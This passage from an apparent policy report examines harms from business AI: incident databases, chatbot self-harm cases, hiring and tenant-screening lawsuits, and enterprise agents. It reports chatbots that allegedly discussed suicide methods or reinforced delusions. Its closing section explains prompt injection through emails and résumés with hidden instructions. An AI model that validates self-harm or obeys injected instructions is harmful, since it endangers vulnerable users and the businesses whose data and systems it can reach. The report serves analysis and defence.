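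A single customer is also unlikely to see a rare fault. If the tool badly misreads one résumé in 10,000, a retailer with 600 applicants has a 94% chance of never encountering the fault. A vendor that processes a million résumés should expect about 100 cases, but it will notice them only if it checks for them or its customers have a way to report them.

An outside auditor can help, but only with enough access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, in its discussion of Local Law 144, that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor who sees only the ratings can measure a gap between groups but may be unable to tell whether the model, the vendor's prompt or the retailer's job description caused it. The retailer needs to know the cause because it can rewrite a job description itself but has to ask someone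 else to fix a model.

A large bank can refuse to buy unless the vendor provides access to test results, notice of updates and a right to audit, but a family firm will get these terms only if the vendor gives them to every customer.

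## Do incident records show that business AI does less harm than consumer AI?

Incident records cannot show whether business AI does less harm than consumer AI, because none of the three main public collections labels incidents by type of buyer. Individual cases are more informative. Some of the most serious recorded harms involve consumer chatbots, while failures of business products have mostly hurt people who were not party to the contract.

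### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review it. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1828. Recent entries include a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and a Taiwanese scam ring accused of using voice-changing software to help defraud more than 20,000 people.

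The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 17,000 entries in September 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The total therefore includes warnings as well as harm. For example, one September entry is a speech by the UN's human rights chief about the risks of advanced AI.

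The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. The tracker adds detail but is not independent evidence, since it also lacks any event missing from the database.

Several labels come close to identifying the buyer. The OECD labels entries by industry, business function and affected stakeholders, but its "consumers" label describes who was harmed, not who bought the system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* sort a few hundred incidents by sector and put 20 of them in wholesale and retail trade. That category could include both a shop's customer chatbot and its tool for ranking job applicants. The database also applies its "Enterprise AI systems" tag to Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Amazon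 reportedly built for itself and so did not involve a sale to another business.

A researcher could read every entry and add the missing label, but news stories often leave out how the user got the product. When a lawyer files citations that ChatGPT invented, for example, the account might be her own or her firm's.

### Why a better count would still mislead

Even if a database recorded every buyer, comparing business and consumer AI would also require figures on use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count mixes up how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use goes wrong.

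Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much this matters. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase. The researchers then used OpenAI's figures and data on web traffic to estimate what had happened in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
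| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose, but harm per conversation fell. These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. For most business uses, nobody has published even rough figures, such as how many résumés AI tools rank in a year or how many of those rankings are wrong.

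Self-driving cars allow a direct check on incident counts, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used statistical models to infer from the AI Incident Database when the risk was low, growing or under control. The results agreed with those from California's mandatory reports about as often as they would by chance. Cars crash in public, where journalists can see them, so incident counts are probably an even poorer guide to the risk from software that runs inside a company.

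Confidentiality hides many business failures. If the retailer finds a fault in its hiring tool, it can complain to the vendor, get a discount and tell nobody else. Rejected applicants are unlikely to report the fault because they don't know about it. By contrast, a consumer who has an alarming chatbot conversation can send a screenshot to a journalist. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) note in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that companies often keep details of their AI uses secret for competitive, legal or security reasons, and that the database favours events that attracted press or academic attention.

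Editors' choices also affect the totals. Editors added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch has 19 entries about errors in court filings and other formal records, and 11 about chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, but these counts don't show that professionals' use of AI is more harmful.

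Scams are also so common in the records that they obscure the comparison. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 57% of incidents from 2025, and most cases in that category across all years are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The victims are often members of the public, but the scammer may have used a consumer app, a business account or free software on his own computer.

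Finally, a single incident can affect one person or millions. In August 2026 the OECD monitor added one entry for ClarityCheck, a face-search service that had left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. The AI Incident Database also has one entry for a Washington man who lost $13,000 to a caller who used an imitation of his daughter's voice. MIT's tracker rates the severity of each incident, but it does not capture harms that build up across many events. A hiring tool that slightly underrates older applicants at thousands of shops could do a lot of damage without causing an event that a newspaper would report.

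### Self-harm, minors and emotional dependence

Families have linked several deaths to consumer chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his confidant and had discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and harm to teenagers' mental health. The settlements leave open whether a court would have found that the chatbots caused the deaths.

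Atherton's list for mid-2026 contains more allegations of this kind. Character.AI chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content. An OpenAI model allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide, and ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before he had a pulmonary embolism.

These are individual cases, but many people talk to chatbots while in distress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users that December, so the same share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened the app, and some probably got useful help. OpenAI estimated that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment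 to ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, which are designed for personal conversation, and 12% used them for emotional support.

A tool for reconciling invoices rarely creates these risks. An accounts clerk gives it a supplier's bill and a purchase order, and it reports whether the amounts match. The clerk is an adult at work, the task takes seconds, and the vendor gains nothing if she grows fond of the software. In the cases that reached the news, by contrast, people had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Companion products are built to be engaging and tend to validate what the user thinks. Some models' safeguards have also weakened over long conversations, though later models do much better.

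It would therefore be pointless to make the invoice tool's vendor check users' ages or write a protocol for suicidal customers, though companies that sell AI companions to teenagers should have to do both. For these harms, NetChoice is right to object to applying such rules to workplace software.

But the invoice tool is safer because of what it does and who uses it, and the type of sale doesn't reliably indicate either. A lonely employee can also confide in a general-purpose assistant on a work laptop, and a business customer can put a model in front of small children. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, would discuss sexual topics and where to find knives. OpenAI then suspended the toymaker, a business customer whose users were the people that rules on consumer chatbots are meant to protect.

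### When business products fail

#### McHire

The real case closest to the retailer's hiring tool is McHire, the recruitment site that McDonald's restaurants use. Its chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and asks them screening questions. Paradox.ai, an application vendor, supplies the chatbot.

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old Paradox.ai test account by entering "123456" as both username and password. They could then open applicants' chats by changing a number in a request. The chats included names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers estimated that up to 64 million records were accessible. Paradox.ai fixed the problem promptly and said that only the researchers had viewed applicants' information this way.

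McHire did one narrow job for a very large buyer under a contract, so three of the premises for lighter duties were arguably true of it. Those conditions did little to protect the applicants, who would have suffered most of the harm if a criminal had found the flaw first. A thief who knew that someone had just applied to McDonald's could have posed as a recruiter and asked for their bank details. The case is therefore strong evidence against the premise that harm stays within the contracting parties.

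The case is much weaker evidence about model-level duties. The fault was in passwords and access controls, so no testing of the language model would have revealed it, though a routine security test by the vendor probably would have.

#### Deloitte Australia

Under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on a system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's findings and recommendations had not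 changed.

The case is fairly good evidence that contracts assign responsibility. Deloitte had promised a sound report, delivered a flawed one and returned part of the money. But neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. The department could recover money under the contract only because someone who was not a party to it had read the footnotes.

The premise that business buyers are experts has weaker support. Deloitte sells advice on managing AI and employs plenty of people who know that language models invent sources, but nobody checked every reference on this project. If the errors had affected the recommendations, jobseekers could have lost income, and a refund to the government would not have helped them.

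#### Cases added in 2026

The AI Incident Database added several comparable cases in 2026, though some of the events happened earlier and many of the details are still allegations.

| Case | What reportedly went wrong | Who bore the cost, or could have | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell, a large US law firm | An emergency bankruptcy motion contained AI-generated legal errors | The court, the other parties and the firm's client | Buyers are expert |
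| Westlaw CoCounsel, an AI tool for lawyers | It produced false legal quotations in a federal case | The court and the lawyer's client | Uses are narrow |
| KPMG, a consultancy | A report contained invented citations and inaccurate case studies about AI agents | Readers who relied on it | Buyers are expert |
| Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical centre | A radiology study used patient data in AI tools without authorisation | Patients, although the centre has no indication that anyone misused the data | Harm stays within the contract |
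| Motive, which sells dashcams to trucking companies | Its cameras allegedly collected drivers' biometric data without consent | Drivers | Harm stays within the contract |
| TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery | It allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke | The patient | Harm stays within the contract |

CoCounsel is a useful test of Salesforce's argument that curated data leads to fewer false statements. It is a specialised product from a company with a large, carefully edited legal library, but it reportedly still invented quotations. It may well do so less often than a general chatbot, which would justify some confidence in it, but a lawyer would still need to check each quotation before filing it.

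Most of these failures are far less serious than the death of a teenager. A judge can strike out a bad citation, and a consultancy can issue a corrected report. But as the surgical case shows, the severity depends partly on which businesses buy the AI. Hospitals are among them, and their mistakes can be fatal. At most, a regulator could fairly infer that office software which only produces documents for experts to check is unlikely to cause physical harm directly.

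The database also lists business products that allegedly scored job applicants in secret or helped landlords set rents, and AI agents that acted on companies' accounts and systems. Those cases involve either broad permissions or decisions about individuals, and an incident involving a faulty footnote is a poor basis for estimating how much harm they can do.

### Do business customers misuse AI less?

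Cohere expected less misuse in business settings because employers control how their staff use internal systems. That control does not prevent misuse that is company policy, and developers have found some companies that misused AI in this way.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbade this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

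None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic was not a neutral observer, since it competes with all three and used the episode to argue for export controls it already supported. But it described specific evidence, including shared payment methods and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies had to get it by deception. They used resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Because the three were not ordinary business customers who broke a contract, the case does not show that legitimate customers often misuse AI.

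The incident does show that a developer learns little from knowing that traffic comes through a business channel. The fake accounts reached Claude through its API and other companies' cloud platforms, as corporate software does, and at least one reseller mixed requests for the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often.

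The campaign was hard to recognise from any single prompt. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights, a request any consultancy might make. Anthropic recognised the campaign because tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A rule that let developers stop monitoring business traffic would have made the campaign much harder to detect.

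Some alleged misuse requires no fake accounts because it serves the customer's own aims. Atherton lists a claim that petrol station operators in California used the pricing product Kalibrate to coordinate higher petrol prices, and a report that an AI tool backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules. If these accounts are accurate, supervision by the employer would not have helped, since the employer stood to gain. Drivers would have paid more for petrol, and officials would have had a distorted picture of public opinion.

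Threat reports still cannot show whether businesses misuse AI more or less often than individuals. Developers publish the cases they catch and consider worth describing, and a careful company that breaks the rules on a small scale may never appear. Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns also gives no misuse rate for ordinary business accounts or individual ones. Developers could partly fill this gap by publishing how many accounts of each type they have, how many they ban and why. Suppliers that seek lighter duties by arguing that their customers behave better are well placed to provide those figures.

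## Who is harmed when a business's AI makes decisions about people?

Job applicants, tenants and patients have begun to sue over AI that helped businesses make decisions about them. Their lawsuits often provide more information about the harm than incident databases do, because the companies have to explain who supplied the tool and who made the decision. But most of the suits are unfinished, and a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim at an early stage has only assumed, without deciding, that the plaintiff's account is true.

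### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, explained on another page of the site, did not allow people to apply after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

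Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a remarkable submission because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

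The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for its own system. Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot. He had bought a ticket from the company he was suing, read the false statement himself and kept a screenshot. An applicant whom the retailer's hiring tool rates too low has none of these advantages.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be the employer's agent?

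Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform and been turned down every time. He says one of the jobs had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the company offering it. He could see only the rejections, so he inferred from their timing that software was responsible. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

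Workday supplied the platform and its screening features, and the employers decided whom to hire, but Mobley sued Workday. US laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, but their definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software to do it.

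Lin gave an example of where this liability stops. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because it had no part in choosing whom to reject. Mobley alleged that Workday's software, by contrast, participated in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

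She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it do not know what it does. Those employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor is not their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not plausibly alleged that it found candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

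#### The 2025 order on a collective action

In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then opt in to his age-discrimination claim. To join, a person must have applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the applicant, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

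Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that an applicant with a "low" result could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend.

Workday also argued that employers choose whether to switch on its AI and that its effects could differ between employers. Lin replied that the group's members all challenged the same recommendation system, so they could use shared evidence to try to show that it disadvantaged older people. She left Workday free to prove later that the system does not work uniformly.

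The scale could be very large. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period. That figure covers every rejection on the platform, including those in which AI played no part.

#### Where the case stood in late 2026

In March 2026, Lin again let disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June she allowed claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, a vendor acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not have to prove a case against each employer first. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley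 v. Workday, Inc*.

By September the applicants were also seeking to sue as a class, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

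No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, but the rulings establish that a vendor can be sued as an employer's agent. Selling to businesses therefore does not always protect a supplier from legal claims by the people its product affects.

### Louis v. SafeRent: a score the landlord could not change

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her an apartment. The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords. Louis sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

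SafeRent told the court that it had not made the decision, because it scored applicants and left landlords to accept or refuse them. But the landlord Louis applied to said it could not change the outcome.

Louis and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers. Ignoring vouchers could be a serious flaw. On average, public housing authorities pay more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. The firm also says that landlords could not adjust the score or make it account for vouchers. The plaintiffs argued that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders, partly because those groups have lower median credit scores.

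SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act, the main US law against housing discrimination, did not cover a company that makes no housing decisions. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley disagreed, reasoning that the Act prohibits certain conduct and does not limit liability to whoever makes the final decision (Orrick, 2023). She allowed the discrimination claim to proceed against both SafeRent and the management company.

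SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault. The money was for voucher holders in Massachusetts who had been refused housing because of their scores. SafeRent also agreed to change its product:

- For five years, its reports on voucher holders will contain neither a score nor a recommendation to accept or decline based on one.
- A landlord who requests a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a publicly funded voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).
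- If SafeRent develops a new screening score, an outside party whom the plaintiffs accept must validate it.

In the *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024), Kelley kept the power to enforce the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes. These conditions will probably help future applicants more than the money will, because one change at the vendor reaches all the landlords it supplies. But they depend on landlords certifying truthfully, and they don't help people with poor credit and no voucher. Louis found another apartment, but it cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

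#### A trial that the vendor won

Six days before Kelley's ruling, a Connecticut judge decided a housing case in favour of the same vendor, SafeRent. The company was formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, according to GBLS's *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024).

After an accident left Mikhail Arroyo severely disabled, his mother applied for him to move in with her. The application failed because he had been arrested for minor theft the year before the accident. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), the leasing staff did not tell her the reason. After a trial, Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled for the vendor on the housing-discrimination claim but awarded Arroyo $4,000 plus legal fees under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies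 that compile reports on people.

Bryant had heard all the evidence, while Kelley had ruled only on whether the plaintiffs' claims were plausible. Plaintiffs who get past that early stage can still lose.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth: an insurer and its own algorithm

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued the health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth had bought the algorithm's supplier, naviHealth, in 2020, so the supplier and the deployer belonged to the same group.

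The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health plans run by private insurers, mostly for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family says that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of physical therapy, and that they then spent $12,000 to $14,000 a month on his care until he died in 2023.

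UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company decides coverage using Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. Patients could see that UnitedHealth had refused to pay, and could appeal. But the plaintiffs allege that staff would not show them the algorithm's reports, saying the reports were proprietary.

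The most quoted allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. But when so few people appeal, an insurer could make many mistakes and rarely have to correct them.

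In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. Tunheim did not find that the algorithm had replaced the staff and physicians.

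The surviving claims rest on the patients' contract with their insurer. The retailer's job applicants have no such contract, so they could not sue on that basis even if the retailer had promised the vendor that a recruiter would read every résumé.

### The Eightfold suit: a right to see the score

In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, which supplies AI hiring software to large employers. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside their applications and gives employers a score from zero to five for how well each person fits the job. They say applicants never see this score and cannot correct mistakes in it.

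The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law under which Arroyo won his $4,000, so their case does not depend on proving discrimination. A company that sells such reports to employers must let people see and dispute their files, and an employer must give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates or its customers have provided.

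A claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act may suit applicants better than a discrimination claim, since one applicant can show that she received no copy of a report without knowing how the hiring tool treated anyone else. The main difficulty is that the law may not cover the tool. Congress passed it in 1970 with credit bureaus and background checks in mind, and a vendor can argue that software which helps an employer read its own applications is different. Even if the applicants win, the right to see a score would not make the score fair, though it would let an applicant point out that the tool had missed her last job.

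### One vendor's error at many firms

Suppose 20 retailers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 will reject a qualified person who applies to each of them is 0.1 to the 20th power, or one in 100 billion billion. If they all use one tool that gives her the same rating each time, the chance is 10%.

For 10,000 qualified people who each apply to all 20 retailers, the results would be:

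| | Independent errors | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per person | 2 | 2 |
| People whom no retailer wrongly rejects | About 1,200 | 9,000 |
| People whom all 20 wrongly reject | Practically none | 1,000 |

The average error rate is the same, so an auditor who checked each retailer separately would see no difference. Most applicants are better off with the shared tool, but it harms the 1,000 people whom all 20 retailers wrongly reject. Someone whom only two retailers misjudge can still work for one of the other 18, while someone whom all 20 misjudge may reasonably conclude that she isn't good enough and stop applying.

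Real tools are less uniform than this, because job descriptions and settings differ. According to Workday's November filing, 112 of the employers that the applicants described in their declarations had switched on one of the disputed AI features, and nearly 500 had not. Someone who applied to 20 of those employers at random would encounter the features at about four of them. Workday adds that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, so even those four might not make the same mistake.

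Employers that use different vendors can also make the same error if those vendors built on the same underlying model. Patients face a similar risk with insurers. In December 2023, members of Humana's Medicare plans sued that company too, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care.

A shared vendor can also make a pattern easier to notice. Lin treated Mobley's rejections across many employers and industries as a sign that their common software might be the cause. This was a sensible reason to let the case continue, but it is weak proof. Even without discrimination, a good candidate with a 2% chance of getting each job has about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. To show that the software is at fault, applicants need to know how it rated many other people.

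### Who has the evidence?

Employers and vendors hold the ratings, and the applicants in *Mobley* have had trouble getting them from either. In 2025, Judge Lin thought Workday could probably retrieve the data it needed to identify people in the group, because its contracts let it access customers' data under a court order. But in May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. She found that Workday did not legally control the data because it had no right to obtain it on demand. Under the contract, the customer owns its content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

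*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some of the employers and other outside parties the applicants had approached told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together. Six months later, Workday was arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people in the group. Workday may be right about many of them, but a contract the applicants never signed has made it harder for them to find out.

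Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias test results. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias. Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies also put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. If vendors follow that advice, more of them may test their tools, because bad results will be less dangerous to them. However, applicants and employers will not be able to check the results.

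Workday did not cause all of the delay. In January 2026, a week before a deadline, the applicants' lawyers asked for six more months and blamed Workday for slow or incomplete disclosure. In the *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) order, Judge Lin suggested that the lawyers needed to change their approach significantly or bring in other lawyers. Even so, Mobley first sued in February 2023, and few rejected applicants could keep a case going for that long.

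Consumer-protection law can sometimes protect people who have no contract with a vendor, even when the vendor's customers are businesses. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city's consumer-protection law applies to RentGrow, which sells tenant-screening reports to landlords, because its service helps determine what happens to rental applicants.

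### The vendors' replies

Workday's main reply is that it only supplies a tool. It told HR Dive, a trade publication, that its products do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of hiring. This is a good defence if recruiters consider each application, but a weak one if they read only the top-ranked ones. Recruiters' practices may differ between customers of the same vendor.

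Vendors also say the customer sets the criteria. Lin partly accepted this argument when she excluded from the collective action anyone whom Workday's software had screened using only the employer's own rules. By the same reasoning, the retailer should answer for a rule it wrote, while the vendor or the developer is better placed to explain a bias the tool has learned. Many ratings will reflect both. A court could separate the two by running the same applications with the retailer's settings changed, but only with access to the tool.

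The strongest reply is that human decisions are also biased, and a tool may well be fairer than the recruiters it replaces. If a retailer's recruiters choose women at 80% of the rate they choose equally qualified men, and the tool would raise that to 95%, banning the tool would hurt women. Software is also easier to examine and correct than recruiters are. A vendor can submit the same résumé a thousand times with only the name changed, and can fix a fault for every customer at once.

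A vendor that defends its tool as less biased than human recruiters needs to publish results for both on similar applications. It also needs to check whether the tool keeps rejecting the same people. Even a tool with less bias on average could still reject an applicant for every job she applies for if the employers all use it, while a biased recruiter at one business can keep her only from a job there.

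## What changes when a business gives an AI agent broad permissions?

A hiring tool that only rates applicants does no harm until someone acts on a rating. An agent can act on the rating itself, for example by sending the rejection email. The damage it can do depends on the quality of its model and on its permissions, meaning what its accounts and credentials allow it to read, change or send.

### How an enterprise agent works

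Suppose the retailer uses an agent to deal with customers' emails about late deliveries. The process usually has four steps:

1. An employee gives the agent a task, or a program starts it automatically every morning.
2. The software around the model sends the model the task, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a search of the mailbox or a lookup of orders.
3. The model responds with a request to use one of these tools. The software carries out the request under an account's credentials. These are often an access token, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password.
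4. The software adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model requests the next step. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

The model only produces text, so it cannot delete a customer's record unless other software passes its request to the database and the database accepts it. The database generally checks whether the account has permission, not whether the request is sensible. If the agent uses a manager's account, the database treats its requests as the manager's.

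The same model can therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous:

| What the agent can do | What a misunderstanding could cause | What an outsider who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read one mailbox | A wrong summary for an employee | Learn what is in the mailbox, if there is a way to get the text out |
| Also send email | Promises of refunds that the company does not owe | Forward private messages, or deceive customers from the company's own address |
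| Also change the customer database | Lost or altered records for thousands of people | Redirect deliveries, or destroy the records |

If an AI agent misunderstands one task in 1,000 and handles 200 tasks a day, it will make a mistake about once every five days, whatever its permissions. If it can only read one mailbox, the result is a bad summary, which an employee may notice when she opens the email. If it has permission to change the customer database, one mistake could erase every customer's address. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the worst possible mistake would be just as bad.

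Businesses have a good reason to grant broad permissions, because an agent that can only read leaves the rest of the work to employees. A retailer saves little if someone has to copy all the agent's replies into the email program and update every order by hand.

### Prompt injection

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger puts in an email or document. An attacker who uses this technique, called prompt injection, does not need to steal a password, because the agent already has access.

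Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, argues that an attacker can steal data this way when a system can read private data, reads text the attacker may have written, and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Any customer can write to the retailer's email agent, so the retailer has to limit either the private data the agent can read or the ways it can send data out. If the agent can see only the order a customer is asking about, an attacker can steal little.

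Blocking an agent from sending data out would not prevent every kind of damage. An agent with permission to delete records could still destroy them.

Résumés come from strangers and can contain hidden instructions to an AI, although Roy and colleagues' safeguards cut compliance with such instructions to below 6%. If the tool only rates applicants, a successful attack might get one person an undeserved interview. If an agent can open other applicants' files and send email, an attack could do much more harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

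#### EchoLeak

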